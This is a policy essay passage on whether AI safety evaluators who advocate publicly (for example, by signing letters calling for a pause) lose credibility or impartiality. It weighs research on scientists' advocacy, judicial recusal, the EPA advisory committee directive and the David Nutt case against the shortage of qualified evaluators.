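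ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reported that five of the six posts, including a general call for strong action on climate change, did no harm to Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power. The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some kinds of advocacy (quoted in dana1981, *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, 2017). Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017). His caution is reasonable, because one post by a stranger is much less advocacy than a career of campaigning.

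The nuclear result suggests that people react to the particular policy more than to the act of advocating. Some of the same researchers tested this with 2,453 American adults in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). A scientist discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, and either gave only information or also proposed a controversial or uncontroversial solution. The researchers later found errors in their data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). In the corrected figures, a controversial solution for flu lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points compared with information alone. For severe weather, a controversial solution raised it by 0.26, and for climate change, an uncontroversial solution raised it by 0.30. Neither kind of solution had a clear effect for marijuana.

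Beall and colleagues also asked participants what they thought motivated the scientist. On every topic, those who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected personal gain found him less so. Believing that he wanted to persuade people did not lower his credibility. If this holds for AI, an evaluator who says openly that she wants slower development may lose less trust than one whom readers suspect of seeking a job at the developer.

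### Endorsements and party labels

Support for a political candidate reduces trust much more. Before the 2020 presidential election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and gave half of them a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. He compared the reactions of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

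Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). Biden supporters' trust barely rose. The survey also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid-19. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was about 14 percentage points lower among those who had. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement did not noticeably change either group's opinion of the two candidates.

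The drop was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that people were revising their opinion of the journal because they had learned something new, and were not just reacting to the mention of politics. The result only mildly supports disclosure, because those who already expected the endorsement may have reacted less because their opinion of the journal had fallen long before.

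Zhang measured reactions immediately after a single message and could not say whether they lasted. He also thought that endorsements by less famous journals might not damage trust in scientists in general. He attributed the contrast with Kotcher's experiment to the type of advocacy, since urging people to vote for someone goes further than supporting a climate policy.

Political posts also reduce trust in individual scientists. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined the Twitter posts of almost 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% had expressed a view on at least one of five disputed issues, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of other American users. They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with posts based on real ones.

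Participants rated politically neutral academics as the most credible. They rated strong Republicans 39% less credible, strong Democrats 11% less, moderate Republicans 9% less and moderate Democrats 7% less. They were also less willing to read what the partisan academics wrote, and a second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results. Much of the loss came from readers who supported the other party. Democrats trusted Democratic academics about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans. A sample of 135 journalists, many of them liberal, rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones, while the difference for Democratic academics was too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator who takes a partisan position could therefore lose the trust of the other party's supporters without noticing, if most people she knows share her politics.

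In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that an economist could lose credibility with some readers just by sharing research on a politically charged subject. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* similarly concerns how a scientist's account of a disputed risk affects what people assume about her politics. A model evaluator who has signed no public statement may still look like a campaigner to some readers if she reports that a model is dangerous.

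Most people don't object to advocacy by scientists when asked about it in the abstract. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter of participants chose the middle of the scale on questions like this, so the other 77% can't all be counted as agreeing. Conservatives and people on the right were less keen on scientists' involvement in policy.

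Average trust in scientists in the survey was 3.62 out of 5. People rated scientists higher for competence than for integrity, and 57% thought most scientists were honest. Scientists rated lowest for openness, with 42% of people believing that they pay attention to others' views. An evaluator may therefore improve her reputation more by showing that she is willing to change her mind than by giving further proof of her expertise. But the survey asked about scientists as a group. Someone can approve of scientists advocating policies and still distrust a particular scientist who advocates a policy he hates, as Zhang's Trump supporters perhaps did.

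### When the speaker is also a judge

Unlike the scientists in these experiments, judges have to rule on the parties before them. In *Challenges to the Impartiality of State Supreme Courts* (2008), the political scientist James Gibson tested how Americans react when candidates for elected courts speak about policy. He put short stories about such candidates into a representative survey and varied the details. According to a summary in The Monkey Cage (2008), campaign contributions and attack advertisements made people see the courts as less fair, but statements about policy did not.

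This fits Justice Scalia's view in *White* that an announced opinion need not make a judge partial. Gibson's findings about promises are less settled. A promise commits a candidate to a result, so it is closer to a case position than an opinion is. Gibson's *Campaigning for the Bench* (2008) reported that policy promises did reduce a court's legitimacy, but Gibson and Caldeira's *Campaign Support, Conflicts of Interest, and Judicial Impartiality* (2009) said that Americans seemed untroubled even by promises. This evidence alone is a poor basis for a rule about AI evaluators' case positions.

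In the same paper, published in final form in 2012, Gibson and Caldeira tested whether recusal repairs the damage. They gave a representative sample of West Virginians a story based on a real dispute in their state, in which a party to a lawsuit had spent heavily to get one of the judges elected. In some versions the judge stepped aside, and in others he stayed. Recusal restored some of the court's perceived impartiality, but far from all of it. Money the candidate had turned down did about as much harm as money he had accepted. But about a third of participants were unbothered by even the worst version, which Gibson and Caldeira attributed to existing goodwill towards courts.

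Gibson and Caldeira repeated the experiment nationally in *Judicial Impartiality, Campaign Contributions, and Recusals* (2013). According to the summary on Election Law Blog, they again found that recusal helps but doesn't return the court to where it would have been without the conflict. This is one more reason for an AI agency to check an evaluator's ties before assigning her. The finding is weaker evidence about opinions, because the conflict in both experiments was about campaign support, not something a judge had said.

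### How far do these results apply to AI?

If evaluators are like climate scientists, signing a call to halt frontier training might reduce trust in them only slightly on average, though more among people who dislike the idea. Endorsing a candidate because he supported a halt would reduce trust much more. In AI, policy advocacy can come to look like a partisan endorsement. Since senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, some readers may see a letter that looked like policy advice when it was signed as a sign of party allegiance, and neither the signatory nor her employer can control that.

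People also distinguish between kinds of scientist. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for treating all scientific occupations as alike. AI evaluation is a newer profession than climate science, and most people have probably never formed a view of it, but they do have views of the institutions around it. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The questions did not cover independent evaluators, but the results suggest that an evaluator can't rely on much public trust in the agency that employs her or the developer that gives her access. Courts, by contrast, could draw on the goodwill that Gibson and Caldeira described.

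The general public may also be the wrong audience to study. An evaluator needs developers to hand over their models and ministers to read her reports. A developer has money at stake and lawyers who will search for old statements, so it could react much more strongly, and less sincerely, than a survey participant who glanced at one Facebook post.

### Trusted evaluators and accurate ones

Zhang's results show that trust can fall sharply without any change in accuracy. The journal knew as much about vaccines after its endorsement as before, yet Trump supporters who read about the endorsement thought it much less well informed. Murrie's experiment shows that accuracy can also suffer without giving readers much reason for distrust. His experts had professional standing and used standard instruments, so a reader who saw only one side's score would have had little reason to doubt it.

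*Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats credibility as something lay people grant, whereas only other scientists can assess whether the work is objective. In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement because it damages trust. He makes an exception for rare cases in which science gains more than it loses. He relies heavily on endorsements such as *Nature*'s, so his argument applies better to an institute that wants to back a candidate than to an employee who signs a letter about AI training. His proposal that institutions subject their political engagement to ethics review would suit the AI Security Institute or METR quite well.

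An agency that cares mainly about trust will worry about what its evaluators say, while one that cares mainly about accuracy will worry about how they test. A measure that serves one aim may do nothing for the other, or even harm it. Asking the sceptic to delete his remarks might reassure the campaign group, but he would still stop testing after ten attempts. Pairing him with the signatory would probably improve the test, but a newspaper could report that the agency had hired an activist.

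An agency could at least measure its evaluators' accuracy for itself. It could train a model to have a particular hidden ability, mix it with ordinary models, and have its evaluators test them all without knowing which was which. It would then know who had missed the ability and who had reported one that wasn't there. If the signatory and the sceptic made the same mistakes equally often, the developer and the campaign group would have weaker grounds for objecting to either. If the sceptic kept missing the ability and the signatory kept raising false alarms, the agency would have better evidence of bias than their public statements provide, and it would know which parts of each one's work needed a second person.

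## What is lost when people with strong views are excluded or silenced?

An agency could measure how many errors evaluators' opinions cause by testing the evaluators on models with planted abilities. It would also need to know what it loses by excluding people with strong views. A rule against advocacy can keep out qualified experts and deter others who would take the job only if they could keep speaking publicly. It can also stop those who take the job from warning the public about what they find.

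### A small field

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there are already too few people with the right skills to staff the auditing schemes that American legislators are proposing. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin. A Massachusetts bill, which was still before the state legislature in mid-November, would require annual audits of AI companies and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If it applied to five developers, auditors would have to complete at least fifteen risk evaluations and five audits a year.

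METR, probably the best-known evaluator, had 35 staff in August. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise enough money to grow several times larger but could not find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It was offering salaries of up to $503,000. In October it placed six researchers inside Anthropic, equal to about a sixth of its August staff.

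Evaluators recruit many of their staff from the companies they test. Barnes came from OpenAI. She told TIME that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and partly because she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. In September 2026, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving to independent safety research after raising concerns.

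In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the early signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most signatories are probably not looking for work as evaluators, and some would not be good at it. But a ban on past advocacy would rule out all of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

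Evaluators take policy positions too. METR's Chris Painter co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argued for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading AI companies. A law requiring such assessments would create more work for METR, so a critic might reasonably worry more about that interest than about Painter's opinion.

The wording of an impartiality rule can determine which evaluators it excludes, and from what work. Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human, and that just holding AI progress at its current pace "could be a win". He also announced that he was joining METR. A rule excluding anyone with a history of advocacy would keep him from testing any company's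 models, however long ago he wrote the essay. The US federal rule on former employers, if METR had to follow it, would keep him from work involving Anthropic for a year but let him test other companies' models.

A ban on case positions would be harder to apply to him. He wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck, which is a mildly unfavourable judgment of two companies, one of which he had worked at.

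### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 100 people are qualified to test frontier models (all figures here are invented). Sixty once worked for a frontier company. Fifty have taken a public position on policy, including 36 of the former employees. Fifteen of those 50, ten of them former employees, have also taken a position on a particular case. Thirty of the former employees still have a financial tie to a company, such as shares, and nobody else has one.

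| Rule | People left | Former company employees among them |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 100 | 60 |
| Ban on case positions only | 85 | 50 |
| Ban on financial ties only | 70 | 30 |
| Ban on any past advocacy | 50 | 24 |
| Ban on past advocacy and on past company employment | 26 | 0 |

The last row matters because METR's critics have objected to both its staff's beliefs and their ties to the companies. An agency that accepted both objections would lose nearly three-quarters of its candidates, though each objection may sound moderate by itself. If only ten of the 100 candidates knew enough biology to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and they were excluded at the same rate as the rest, the agency would have two or three of them left.

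The table overstates how harsh the two narrower bans need to be. Many of the 30 could return by selling their shares. If the 15 people with positions on cases had each judged only one company, and were split evenly among five companies, a recusal rule would remove three people from any given test. A ban on past advocacy has no similar remedy, because people cannot undo having signed a letter.

The overlap between employment and advocacy affects how many people with inside experience remain after the advocacy ban, though not how many people remain in total. If all 50 advocates were former employees, only ten people who had worked inside a company would be left. If the advocates included all 40 people who had never worked for one, 50 former employees would be left. The overlap may well be high, because people who have seen the work from inside have more to speak about.

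Some of the 50 remaining candidates would have kept strong views to themselves, perhaps because they wanted this kind of job. Once people knew about the ban, a young engineer at an AI company who hoped to become an evaluator would have a good reason not to sign any public statement, so the rule would silence people the agency had never employed.

### The EPA's grant holders

In October 2017, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) directive barred anyone holding an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees, on the ground that members should be independent of the agency. The directive did not similarly bar people who worked for companies the EPA regulates.

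GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared the committees' membership in January 2017 with that of March 2018. On the Science Advisory Board, the number of academics fell from 36 of 47 members to 22 of 44. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, it fell from 11 of 17 to 3 of 15, while government members rose from three to six and industry members from one to three. Academics' share of both boards changed little in the equivalent period after January 2009, when a new president also took office.

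The directive was not the only cause. The EPA told the GAO that it had deliberately reduced the academics' share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one group. The EPA also said that one member of the other board had resigned and five had already served six years, which would explain half of the 12 departures there. The GAO could compare the make-up of only five committees and found no notable change in the other three.

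The effect on the quality of the advice is harder to judge. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises briefs against the directive, which argued that the winners of such competitive grants are likely to be leaders in their fields. The EPA also aims its grants at newly recognised problems, so the people it had paid to study a new pollutant might be among the few who understood it. At a House hearing in 2019, Representative Ralph Norman defended the change as restoring balance. According to the AIP, a witness named Burke replied that Norman was confusing peer review with consulting interested groups, and that peer review is "about expertise and the right disciplines at the table".

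In February 2020, a federal court in New York found that the EPA had not justified the directive. In April the court struck down the ban on grant holders, refusing to leave it in place while the agency looked for a better justification, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. Six days later the D.C. Circuit revived another challenge in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). Judge Tatel wrote that the directive "nowhere confronts the possibility" that it might exclude the best-qualified candidates, as quoted in E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*. He did not decide whether it had shrunk the pool of experts.

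The EPA chose not to appeal the New York ruling and returned to its earlier policies. It accepted that any future blanket ban should be a formal ethics regulation, made with the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics.

The directive concerned money, so it is not a direct test of a ban on opinions, but it shows how a seemingly neutral rule can remove mostly one kind of expert and open seats for people with other loyalties. An American AI agency would invite the same objection in court if it barred past advocates from its advisory panels without first estimating how many specialists it would lose.

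### David Nutt and the drugs council

David Nutt's dismissal in Britain shows how removing one outspoken expert can lead others to leave. Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose members advise ministers but are not government employees. In a lecture at King's College London in October 2009, he said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also said cannabis and ecstasy were less harmful than alcohol. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, asked him to resign, saying he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice (Laurance, 2009, *Sacked*).

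Although Johnson spoke of impartiality, his objection was more about loyalty than prejudgment. Nutt, the chairman of an official body, was publicly contradicting the government's policy. The council had already reviewed both drugs and ministers had rejected its advice, so Nutt was mostly defending conclusions he had reached after hearing the evidence. Johnson could fairly reply that the council would have to consider these drugs again, and that ministers would find it hard to work with a chairman who campaigned against their decisions.

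Two members of the government's drugs advisory body resigned within days of Nutt's dismissal. The first was Les King, a chemist, who said that Johnson had denied Nutt his right to free speech, according to The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009). That left 28 members, according to *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009). Three more resigned after talks with Johnson, according to the campaign site CannabisNI. Johnson had therefore lost five of Nutt's 30 colleagues without trying to remove any of them. One of the five, Simon Campbell, called the dismissal "an unnecessary humiliation for such a respected scientist", as quoted in *Scientific advisors lash out at the government*.

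These losses were limited. Twenty-five members stayed, and the council kept advising ministers. The public still heard Nutt's warnings, because his dismissal made them front-page news. He kept his university post, and much of the evidence on drugs was in published journals. By contrast, an AI evaluator who lost her job could rarely cite the evidence behind her warnings.

More than 50 senior scientists proposed a statement of principles on independent advice. The government then drafted its own, and eminent scientists objected to the draft, as the BMJ's *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* reported. The final version, *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, came out in March 2010. It protects independent advisers from political interference and lets them publish their research and talk to the media, even when their advice conflicts with government policy.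 In return, advisers should say in what capacity they are speaking and accept that ministers may decide on other grounds.

Under the principles, ministers and advisers should also avoid undermining mutual trust. That clause is vague enough for a future minister to use against another adviser like Nutt. Nutt told the Science Media Centre that trust is a two-way process and "not something that can be imposed by ministerial decree". The other principles would still suit outside experts on AI panels, and they show that a government can set terms for advisers' public comments without forbidding them.

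Unlike people who resign, people who never apply for a job because of its restrictions leave no record, so nobody can say how many an advocacy ban would put off. Benton's reasons for joining METR suggest that it would put off some. He wrote that politicians would not find the will to restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and that he wanted to help change this. Someone with that aim might accept a quiet period during each test, but a permanent ban on discussing policy would remove much of their reason for doing the work. METR already struggles to fill posts at half a million dollars a year, so it probably couldn't make up for such a ban by raising pay.

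### Who speaks if evaluators do not?

The case for letting evaluators speak rests on what they know and who pays them. Company staff know the most about unreleased models, but their employers have a stake in what they say. Campaigners can speak freely but seldom see inside a company. If evaluators must stay silent, the public will hear about frontier AI mostly from people with a financial interest and people who are partly guessing.

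Silencing evaluators with strong views would harm both sides of the argument about AI risk. If a campaign group claimed that a new model could end the world, an evaluator who had tested the model and thought the claim absurd could not say so. A colleague who thought the developer's reassurances were empty could not say that either.

Some useful warnings also do not fit into a test report. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that companies had cut some testers' time with a model before its release from weeks to days. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research publicly argued that testing should start during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. A company racing to release a model has little reason to raise either point. Hobbhahn was taking a policy position, and his experience as an evaluator made it worth hearing.

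Excluding evaluators with known views would not necessarily bring in neutral ones. When White House officials and AI executives complained that existing evaluators were too close to the companies, people suggested odd replacements, as Curi reported. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients. None of these candidates is obviously more impartial than METR, and companies reviewing their rivals would have a direct interest in the result.

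One reply is that evaluators can publish findings without recommending anything. METR contributed to the public debate by publishing its finding on the speed of Anthropic's progress, without proposing a policy. This reply works well for bodies that control their own publications but poorly for CAISSI, which has stopped reporting on how safely particular models perform. If an agency can withhold its findings and forbid its staff to comment, the public gets neither the findings nor the staff's views. An agency that wants its staff to stay out of policy debates should therefore promise to publish their results, with dangerous details removed, by a fixed date.

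Defenders of silence also point out that other experts can speak. That worked in Nutt's case because drug researchers outside the council could read the same studies. It works less well for unreleased models, which few outsiders have tested. A university scientist can explain why loss of control is possible in principle but cannot tell the public what happened in a test she has not seen. If evaluators publish more of their results, more outsiders can argue about what those results mean, and the public loses less when the evaluators themselves stay out of the debate.

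The most practical objection is that an outspoken evaluator may lose access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access to private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Governments can be just as sensitive, as Collin Burns's removal over a reported tie to Anthropic suggests. If METR lost its place inside Anthropic because a researcher had called for a halt, the public would lose evidence that nobody else could supply and gain only one more opinion on a subject that already has plenty. An evaluator might sensibly ask its researchers not to take public positions, even if signing a policy letter does little to reduce public trust.

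But a company that would shut out an evaluator over an open letter might also shut her out over a bad result, and silence about policy will not protect her from that. Chan traced short testing windows and limited access to the same dependence on companies' goodwill. The Massachusetts bill would partly fix this by giving auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less need to please the companies. They would still need legislators to keep the law in force, which is a reason to be careful about endorsing candidates but hardly justifies saying nothing about AI.
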